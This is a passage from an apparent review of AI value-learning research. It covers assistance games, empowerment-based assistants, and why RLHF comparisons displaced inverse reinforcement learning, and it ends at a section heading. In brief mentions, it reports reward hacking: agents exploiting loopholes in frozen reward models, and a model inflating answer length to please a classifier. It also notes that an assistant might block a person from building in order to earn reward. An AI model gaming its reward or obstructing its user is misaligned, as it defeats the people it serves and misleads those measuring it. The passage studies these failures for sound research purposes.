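In one assistance game, a person and an assistant build a house together on a plot of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see a transparent blueprint of the house. Each can move, place a block or break one. Both earn a point when an action brings the plot closer to the blueprint and lose a point when one takes it further away. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, but the assistant can still make good guesses because houses have walls and roofs, and it can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the rest.

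The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that tries out actions and makes the successful ones more likely. The resulting assistant built essentially nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place very few. After that, it had trouble learning from the score, which also depended on the person's moves and could fall even after a sensible guess. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and trained it further to choose the right type of block. This raised its share of the house to 7%, but they warn that an assistant rewarded this way might stop the person from building to do the work itself.

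AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. A neural network looks at the history of the game and predicts which block the blueprint has at each location and what the person will do next. It also suggests promising moves and estimates how many points will follow. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of moves. It cannot look up the reward for a move, so it averages over the blueprints it considers possible:

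$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $\theta$ is a blueprint, $h$ is the history so far, and $\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$ is the network's probability for that blueprint after taking the latest moves into account. If the network gives a 70% probability to a stone block at some location and 30% to empty space, placing stone there is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points on average. If the probability of stone were 40%, placing it would be worth −0.2, and the assistant would do better to keep watching.

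This assistant worked with the same simulated person that PPO had failed to help. It built 27% of the house and reduced the person's own building actions from 200 to 158.

### Choosing a simulated player

The assistant needs far more practice than real people could give it, so it trains with a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players. Two had learned to build houses efficiently through reinforcement learning, one by a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three were trained to imitate real players from recordings of 18 games by five people. In half of the games, an experienced player had helped. The last three combined imitation with planning. They searched for moves that would complete the blueprint, but favoured moves that were likely under the imitation model.

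The table shows both efficient builders and the most accurate player of every other kind. Prediction error is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to what people did.

| Simulated player | Error in predicting people who built alone | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, approximating Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal, using search | 6.85 | 100% |
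| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

An error of 1.89 corresponds to an average probability of about 15% for each action a person took, and an error of 12.23 to about one in 200,000. So the usual assumption of noisy rationality described these players very badly, even though they all had the same simple goal. The near-optimal players also produced the assistants that worked worst with the other simulated players.

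The best assistants came from using a simulated player that combined imitation with planning, although pure imitation predicted people slightly better. This fits Christiano's argument that predictive accuracy is the wrong test of an error model. The pure imitator built much more slowly than the people it copied, probably because its small errors accumulated. Planning added the assumption, missing from imitation, that people are trying to complete the blueprint.

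The researchers also had to choose how much weight to give planning. The simulated player built 60% of the house in five minutes when planning had a lot of weight, and 36% when it had little. They chose a setting that gave 44%, close to the 42% that real players built. They could adjust the weight this way because they knew what everyone was trying to build.

### Results with real players

The researchers compared their assistant with two others. The first had learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next move, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The second started from that model and then learned to imitate the expert helper in the recorded games.

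| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built a house under four conditions, in random order after a practice round: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

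The comparison has some weaknesses. The imitator had only half of the 18 recorded games to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised at length and got points for each correct block. Part of the gap may come from that extra practice. The experiment also didn't include an assistant trained with RLHF, the method that assistance games are supposed to improve on. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that in RLHF people normally compare single responses, and that more than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements. It is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. This is a fair reason for leaving RLHF out, but the experiment therefore cannot show which method is better.

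The experiment shows that a machine can plan sensibly while unsure which of an enormous number of goals a person has. It also shows that an imperfect model of people, fitted to at most a few hours of play, can be good enough to help strangers. It provides much less evidence about the kind of human error that concerns the critics. The blueprint defined a mistake as a block in the wrong place, and players could not be tempted to build something they would later regret. Every recorded game also came with its blueprint, so the researchers could separate what people wanted from how well they pursued it.

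### Deciding when to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a chat as an assistance game in which every question carries a penalty. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list a few things the user might mean and judge how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the penalty.

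Suppose a woman asks for a latte and the assistant is 70% sure that she wants oat milk. The right latte is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Ordering at once is worth 0.7 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if she can exchange a wrong latte for the right one, and the exchange subtracts only 0.2, ordering at once is worth $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$ on average, so the assistant should order without asking.

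Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the REVOIR method on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk or for drinks to be served first. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method tested that needed fewer clarifications in total when users could correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh asking a question against risking a wrong answer well. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, asked for very little clarification when it was allowed to reason for longer.

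*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a way to train a model to make this judgement. The assistant practises with a simulated user, receives the penalty for asking as an input, and learns to use it when choosing whether to ask or answer.

REVOIR's test users were also language models, which the researchers had told what to want. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is some evidence that the simulation was realistic. But the simulated users had a definite intention and usually reported it correctly when asked, whereas the woman in the café might say she wants salad and then be annoyed when it arrives. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step towards deployment.

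### Guarantees, and what they assume about people

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) have also looked for proofs, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They study a game with many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. The person and the assistant have to work out a shared code as they play. With only ten preferences and ten actions each, there are $10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible pairs of policies.

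Their algorithms avoid searching through all these pairs. Over enough rounds, they earn on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same.

The guarantee requires the person, as well as the assistant, to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real users will not do. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after each round, which removes most of the difficulty of value learning. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant that influences what people want.

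In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a limit on ordinary IRL that remains even when people make no mistakes. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot starts 25% confident that the person wants A.

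She does want A, so she puts a block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot reasons that someone building A would certainly do this, while someone building B would do it half the time. Its confidence in A rises to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4$$

The robot's confidence in A is still below one half, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Her only other move would have been to put a block on top herself, which is already wrong for A. Whenever the robot's initial confidence in A is below a third, she cannot get the shape she wants.

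Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects the person to choose her moves partly to show it what she wants. If she wanted B, she would put a block on top, because that move rules out A. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants A. They prove that the robot can identify the goal in one step this way whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. They also give an algorithm that checks whether a game meets these conditions.

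The robot can be this certain because it makes a stronger assumption about how the person plans. If she wants B but puts a block at the side without thinking about what the robot will infer, this robot becomes certain that she wants A and builds the wrong shape, whereas the ordinary robot would have built the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier concerns that such robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, but argue that the robots also respond better to what people do. They demonstrate the method in their block example, without human participants.

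### Helping people without inferring what they want

If modelling people's goals is so hard, an assistant might try to help without doing so. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, which is how much the person's actions affect what happens later. Writing $a^H$ for the person's action and $s^+$ for a future state, they measure it as

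$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose a man is equally likely to try the left door or the right one, and both are locked. He stays in the room either way, so his empowerment is zero. If the doors lead to different places, an assistant can help him without knowing where he wants to go by unlocking both. His action then decides where he ends up, and his empowerment rises to $\log 2$, or one bit.

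Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated person who imitated human players.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowering assistant scored highest in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than one acting at random in the second kitchen and much worse in the third, so it was a poor example of value learning.

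The argument that empowerment is good for people also relies on assumptions about their goals. Myers and colleagues prove that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for a person's average reward, provided that the person is Boltzmann-rational, can eventually reach any state, and might have any of a wide range of goals, spread evenly over the possible states. Real goals are not spread evenly, and people often want fewer options. Myers and colleagues' example is a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. The woman in the café might likewise ask a friend to keep the cake out of reach, but an assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to move it back within reach.

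In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. Their assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. For each training example, they find the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and train the assistant to write that much and then stop.

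In a double-blind study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than one that simply kept its suggestions short. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study covered only two competitive programming problems. Predictable code is also not always what the programmer wants, since a common bug can be as predictable as correct code. The training programs were a language model's attempts at programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues did not remove the failed ones.

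Empowering one person can also take options away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. They generated small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that tried to empower the user. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96% of these worlds, depending on the conditions. An assistant that inferred only its user's reward could do similar harm, so the result does not favour value learning over empowerment. It does show that an assistant designed to avoid inferring what people want must still decide whom to help.

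### What comes closest in practice

No deployed assistant appears to learn by solving an assistance game, although AI companies do not publish everything about their training. The entry *Assistance games, assistive agents* in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists only papers as outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work, but they sketch how assistance games could be applied to them. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. Fooling the user would then bring the assistant no reward, because the judge would rely on the description.

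The description would serve the same purpose as the Minecraft blueprint, and someone would have to write it. Writing it is easy enough for a programming task, where hidden tests can define success. It is much harder when a person asks whether to leave their job, because the description would have to state what is good for them before the assistant had learned anything about them.

The closest current practice to an assistance game is training language models with simulated users. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), such projects have consistently used language models to play the user. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), small assistants improved after practising with simulated users, and improved more when their reward came from the simulated user than from a separate judge. However, the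 simulated conversations start from a statement of what the user wants, whereas an assistance game hides it.

The simulated users are also becoming more realistic. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator for replies that a language model cannot easily distinguish from the real user's. This produced better simulations than training the simulator to match a user's exact words. But Christiano's point about prediction still applies, because an assistant could not learn even from a perfect simulation which of a person's choices were mistakes.

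## Why comparisons displaced demonstrations in practice

Assistance games have stayed mostly in research papers, and inferring rewards from demonstrations did too for years. When companies began to train language models on human feedback, they chose RLHF, in which people judge what a system has already produced. There are several possible reasons. People can recognise good behaviour that they can't perform, and judging takes only seconds and little expertise. Fitting a reward to judgements is simpler than solving an IRL problem, and judgements of a system's own behaviour can correct its current faults. A system that copies a demonstrator may never surpass them. The critics' arguments may also have put researchers off IRL. What the researchers wrote at the time supports some of these explanations much better than others.

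### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made comparisons practical for training neural networks. Its first author, Paul Christiano, considers the easy goal inference problem wide open, but the paper doesn't use that argument. He and his colleagues accept that IRL can extract a reward function from demonstrations, but object that people can't demonstrate some behaviours, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

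Their system trains two neural networks together. One is the policy, which controls a simulated robot or plays a video game. The other is a *reward model*, which predicts how good a person would judge a piece of behaviour to be. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She chooses the better clip, marks them as equally good, or says that she can't compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
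3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all her answers so far.

The reward model predicts her answers by applying the Boltzmann rule to the total reward in each clip. If clip A has the higher total but she chooses clip B, training lowers the reward for situations like those in A and raises it for situations like those in B. T-REX later used the same rule, though Christiano and colleagues also allow for some random answers.

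To save human time, the system trains three reward models on different samples of people's answers, then shows people the pairs for which the models' predictions differ most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The judges were mostly contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known reward function, which they hid from the system and used to measure its success. With 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, the system did nearly as well as one that learned from the true reward.

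Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the system beat a standard algorithm trained on the true score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert it never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers then tried tasks that had no reward function. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, a one-legged simulated robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. It is hard to see how anyone could have demonstrated this, and Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how to write a reward function for it by hand. For robots, then, the results support the reason the researchers gave for using comparisons, which is that people can recognise behaviour they can't perform.

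### Cheap answers that carry little information

Cost also mattered. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would be too expensive. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour because a reward model could score the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

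This explains how human feedback became practical, but not why researchers would prefer it to demonstrations. A choice between two clips carries about one bit of information, while someone who plays a game for a minute shows what to do in hundreds of situations. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) calls comparisons an inefficient way to get information from people, yielding only a few hundred bits per hour.

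"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. The system first imitated recorded games by an expert player. It then learned a reward model from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and used that reward to improve its play. In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons instead of a human.

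Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons alone led to no progress. If a system never gets beyond the first room, all its clips look equally bad, so the judge has no reason to prefer one over another.

But imitation alone also did badly. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat imitation in seven of the nine games, and the system outscored the human expert on Pong and Enduro. If the only aim had been to save human time, using both demonstrations and comparisons would have been the sensible choice.

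Ibarz and colleagues also tried a form of IRL. They generated extra comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than any clip of the system's early play, from when it had only imitated the recordings. This helped in the three games that required the most exploration. It hurt performance in Breakout because the expert had never used the game's best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

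### Keeping up with a system's latest faults

Another advantage of comparisons is that people can keep making them throughout training, as the system's behaviour changes. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning. The reward model was therefore trained only on clumsy early play, and its scores for later behaviour were unreliable. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies went on for ever. T-REX, whose ranked recordings were also fixed before training began, learned a reward with a similar fault in Pong.

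Ibarz and colleagues ran a stricter test. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new systems on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new systems learned to exploit loopholes, and the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. If a judge is still comparing clips during training, these tricks start to show up in the clips and the judge can mark them down.

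A fixed set of demonstrations is less useful against a trick that a good player would never try, because her recordings contain nothing that shows what is wrong with it. Christiano and colleagues had experimental evidence for this advantage of comparisons from the start, and it is a good reason to keep using them even where demonstrations are easy to get.

### DeepMind's case against imitation and IRL

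*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the fullest statement of why researchers preferred reward models. Its plan rests on the assumption that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. In Go, for example, anyone who knows the rules can see who won, but it takes an expert to say which moves won the game. Someone who doesn't know the right moves can't demonstrate them, but can still judge the result and leave reinforcement learning to work out which moves led to it.

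The objections to imitation are mostly practical. Imitation needs experts, whose time may be expensive. It also records what experts do but not how they think, so a system may miss the step that mattered, such as an analogy with a problem in another field. Even a perfect imitator is only as good as the person it copies, although it may be faster and more consistent.

The last objection repeats Christiano's point about mimicry, but it doesn't apply to IRL, which is meant to pursue the demonstrator's goals with a better planner. So it can explain why researchers wanted more than imitation, but not why they passed over IRL.

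Leike and colleagues object to IRL itself because behaviour alone does not identify a reward function, citing Ng and Russell as well as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. They add that doing a task yourself can be a poor way to tell a machine what you want, a concern that also motivated assistance games.

The theoretical objection was therefore known by 2018, but it probably wasn't decisive. Christiano and colleagues had developed their method without mentioning it. Leike and colleagues also assume that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that most people can. If that is a good answer to the objection for comparisons, it may be a good one for demonstrations too.

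A fair objection to IRL, which neither paper raises, is that it takes too much computation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes most IRL algorithms as alternating between two linked steps. To test a possible reward function, the algorithm has to solve a planning problem to work out how someone with that reward would behave. It then adjusts the reward and plans again. Testing a reward model against a comparison only requires adding up the rewards in each of the two clips.

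In 2017 the saving was smaller than this suggests, because a system that needs fresh comparisons also has to alternate between improving its policy and updating its reward. Ease of fitting probably helped the method spread, but there is little evidence that it motivated the method's developers.

### Summaries that cost nothing to collect

Language models provide a better test of these explanations, because people can easily demonstrate many of the tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. People often add a short summary to their own Reddit posts, so the researchers had 123,169 posts with human-written summaries without hiring anyone to write them. They still hired people to make 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

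So neither the difficulty of demonstrating the task nor the price of demonstrations can explain their choice. They say they chose comparisons because imitation trains a model for the wrong thing. A model that learns to predict human text gets no special penalty for inventing a fact rather than choosing a different synonym. It also has to assign probability to every human summary in the data, including the bad ones. When it writes on its own, it can drift into situations unlike its training data.

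Stiennon and colleagues did not throw the free summaries away. They first trained a model to imitate them, then used the comparisons to fit a reward model, and finally improved the imitator by reinforcement learning. For a post $x$ and a summary $y$, the full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original imitator, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the imitator. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the new model is 20 times as likely as the imitator to write a certain summary, that summary loses $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.3$ points. The penalty discourages the model from writing text unlike anything the reward model has scored. It also lets the demonstrations keep influencing the model after it has stopped copying them.

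Training on comparisons made a large difference. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, but preferred those of an imitator ten times as large only 43% of the time. They also gave perfect marks to 45% of the summaries by a larger model trained on comparisons, 20% of those by an imitator of the same size, and 23% of the human ones. Imitation had produced a model about as good as the people it copied, as the argument about a ceiling implies.

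The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of the gain. After a correction for length, judges still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

The project also shows that people sometimes need training to judge summaries well. In an earlier study, labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

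### What actually fell away

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. This used their time efficiently, because ranking four answers yields six comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the imitation-trained GPT-3 further on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

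OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

| Work | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | None | 700 for each robot task, 5,500 for each Atari game |
| Ibarz and colleagues | A few recorded games by an expert | Up to 6,800 for each Atari game |
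| Stiennon and colleagues | 123,169 posts with summaries | 64,832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

Developers still trained language models on demonstrations as well as comparisons. The demonstrations came first, in *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate them. Most of the answers that Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked came from models that had already been through this step. But developers no longer tried to infer a reward function from the demonstrations.

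Whether IRL declined also depends on what counts as IRL. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, regard RLHF as a kind of IRL because it infers people's objectives from their feedback. On that broad definition, IRL became part of the standard way to train a chatbot rather than declining. However, the critics' arguments were about people's actions, and the only actions that the reward model in RLHF learns from are judgements.

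Researchers' reasons for using comparisons seem to have changed as they moved from robots to language. They first needed comparisons for tasks that nobody could demonstrate. Language had plenty of demonstrations, but researchers kept using comparisons because these improved models that had already learned what imitation could teach them. Cost became a stronger reason once demonstrations were no longer free. Sun and van der Schaar say that asking users to write ideal answers at scale would be prohibitively expensive and mentally demanding, and that people are often better at choosing between answers than at writing them.

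### Training signals in 2026

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., October 2026) still described supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard process. But the comparisons no longer have to come from people, and some training needs no comparisons.

One simplification removes the separate reward model. With the penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy that earns the most reward, $\pi^*$, has a known form, and rearranging it gives

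$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)}$$

The difference in reward between two answers therefore depends only on how much more likely the trained model is to give each one than the original imitator was. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this to train a language model directly on comparisons, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and needs less memory, but the model no longer gets feedback on its own new answers. In one test that Zeng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning 42% of the time and those of a DPO model 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

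Language models also do much of the judging. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, contains 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and compare answers. People express their values mainly by choosing the principles, not by judging thousands of examples.

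A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming. Zeng and colleagues describe this checking as fundamental to training reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned partly from whether its programs passed a set of tests. In one reproduction of that work, the model earned 2 points for a correct answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for a missing or unreadable one. It also gained or lost 1 point for its formatting.

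Checkable rewards leave a lot out. A version of DeepSeek-R1 trained only on them mixed several languages in its answers, so its developers added later stages with demonstrations and comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar also cite experiments in which even spurious rewards improved a model's performance in mathematics. They suggest that some of the gain comes from learning a useful answer format rather than new ways of reasoning.

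A checkable reward is an objective written by hand, which value learning was supposed to make unnecessary. A handwritten objective works for a sorting program because people agree on what it means for a list to be in order. But Sun and van der Schaar point out that most tasks have no answer a computer can check and still need someone's judgement.

### Rewards from demonstrations return

Sun and van der Schaar list several problems with comparisons: the judgements can be noisy and ambiguous, the costs are high, and companies put users' privacy at risk when they show their data to annotators. They argue that demonstrations can be more informative, especially for personal or open-ended tasks. Researchers are therefore asking again whether demonstrations can provide a reward for language models.

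Most of the new methods train two models against each other. A reward model learns to score the expert's answers above the language model's own, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Both steps are then repeated with the new answers. Unlike a fixed reward, a reward updated this way can penalise the language model's latest faults, which used to be an advantage of comparisons.

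Sun and van der Schaar explain why the result can differ from ordinary imitation. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to cover every kind of answer that appears in the demonstrations. If half the experts write formally and half casually, a model too small to learn both styles may produce an awkward mixture that none of them would write. A model trained against a reward model tends instead to settle on one style and write it well. This partly answers Stiennon and colleagues' complaint that models trained by imitation have to reproduce bad demonstrations along with good ones.

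Zeng and colleagues tested such a method on a seven-billion-parameter language model that had already been fine-tuned on a large set of dialogues. They then used the same dialogues to infer a reward. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, a related method that has no separate reward model, reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29.

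They also trained one reward model on comparisons alone and another on comparisons and demonstrations together. The RewardBench test measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

| Reward model learns from | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56.58% | 63.69% | 69.22% | 71.15% |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 55.37% | 63.98% | 76.75% | 72.63% |

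The average score rose by about one and a half percentage points, and all of the gain came from reasoning. Safety scores hardly changed, and scores for difficult chat fell slightly. Demonstrations seem to have helped the reward model recognise correct answers more than learn what people value.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a reward simple enough to read. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers covering its length, its topics, and another language model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. A simple classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer came from the expert, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability.

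The researchers collected 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and used them to train small Qwen and Gemma models. A third language model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
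| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 73.8% | 75.9% |

PARED improved both models after they had already imitated the same demonstrations, so imitation had not extracted everything useful from them. But for Gemma, using the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward worked much better than inferring a reward from the expert. Qwen won 72.1% of comparisons when trained with PARED alone, which is less than it won with imitation alone.

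### Values or a better training signal

These results show that a reward inferred from demonstrations can improve a language model. It doesn't follow that the reward represents what the demonstrator values. In Zeng and colleagues' formulation, the reward has to explain why an expert with policy $\pi_E$ gives the answers she does. If the reward model is flexible enough and has unlimited data, the best fit is

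$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt. An answer scores highly if the expert gives it more often than the original imitator does. This is nearly the same as scoring each action by the logarithm of how often a person takes it, which Rawat and Rust showed would reproduce her behaviour perfectly without revealing what she wants. Her bad habits score as well as her good ones.

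PARED's reward is even closer to imitation, because it depends on the model in training as well as on the expert. Suppose the expert gives a certain kind of answer 30% of the time and the model gives it 10% of the time. An ideal classifier would put the probability that such an answer came from the expert at $0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75$. Once the model also gives it 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.5. When the model matches the expert everywhere, every answer gets the same score, so the reward no longer guides training. A reward that represented the expert's values would still rank some answers above others, and would rank some above any she had given. Wiliński and colleagues describe PARED as a form of imitation learning.

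One of their experiments shows the effect of training a model too far on such a reward. The expert's answers averaged 532 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and the classifier had learned to associate length with the expert. After the researchers stopped updating the classifier, the model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training. By the end, the classifier scored the expert's real answers above the model's in fewer than 8% of pairs, but the model won only 58.1% of comparisons with the original Qwen. When the researchers kept updating the classifier, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the model won 85.8% of comparisons.

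Updating solved the problem by bringing the model's answers back towards the expert's typical length. The classifier still had no information about why she wrote answers of that length, or when a shorter one would have served her reader better. The reward can be useful without this information if the aim is to write roughly as well as the expert, but a machine meant to surpass her would need it.

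The new methods also rely on an assumption about error. Zeng and colleagues treat the demonstration as better than the model's own answer in every pair, which they consider reasonable if the experts are good. The same assumption hurt Ibarz and colleagues' system in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

The expert demonstrations in these experiments came from language models rather than people. A language model generated the dialogues that Zeng and colleagues used, and GPT-5.1 wrote Wiliński and colleagues' demonstrations for adults and children. If GPT-5.1 tends to be too cautious with children, PARED can't distinguish that from good judgement, and will reward the smaller model for being just as cautious.

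## Whether comparisons escape the problem of human error

A reward learned from demonstrations can score an expert's bad habits as highly as her good ones. Comparisons are also fallible behaviour, even though people say directly which output is better. The people who make comparisons, usually called *raters*, choose between two outputs, and a machine has to infer what they value from those choices. To do that, it needs a model of how raters choose, including the mistakes they make.

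### The error model inside the formula

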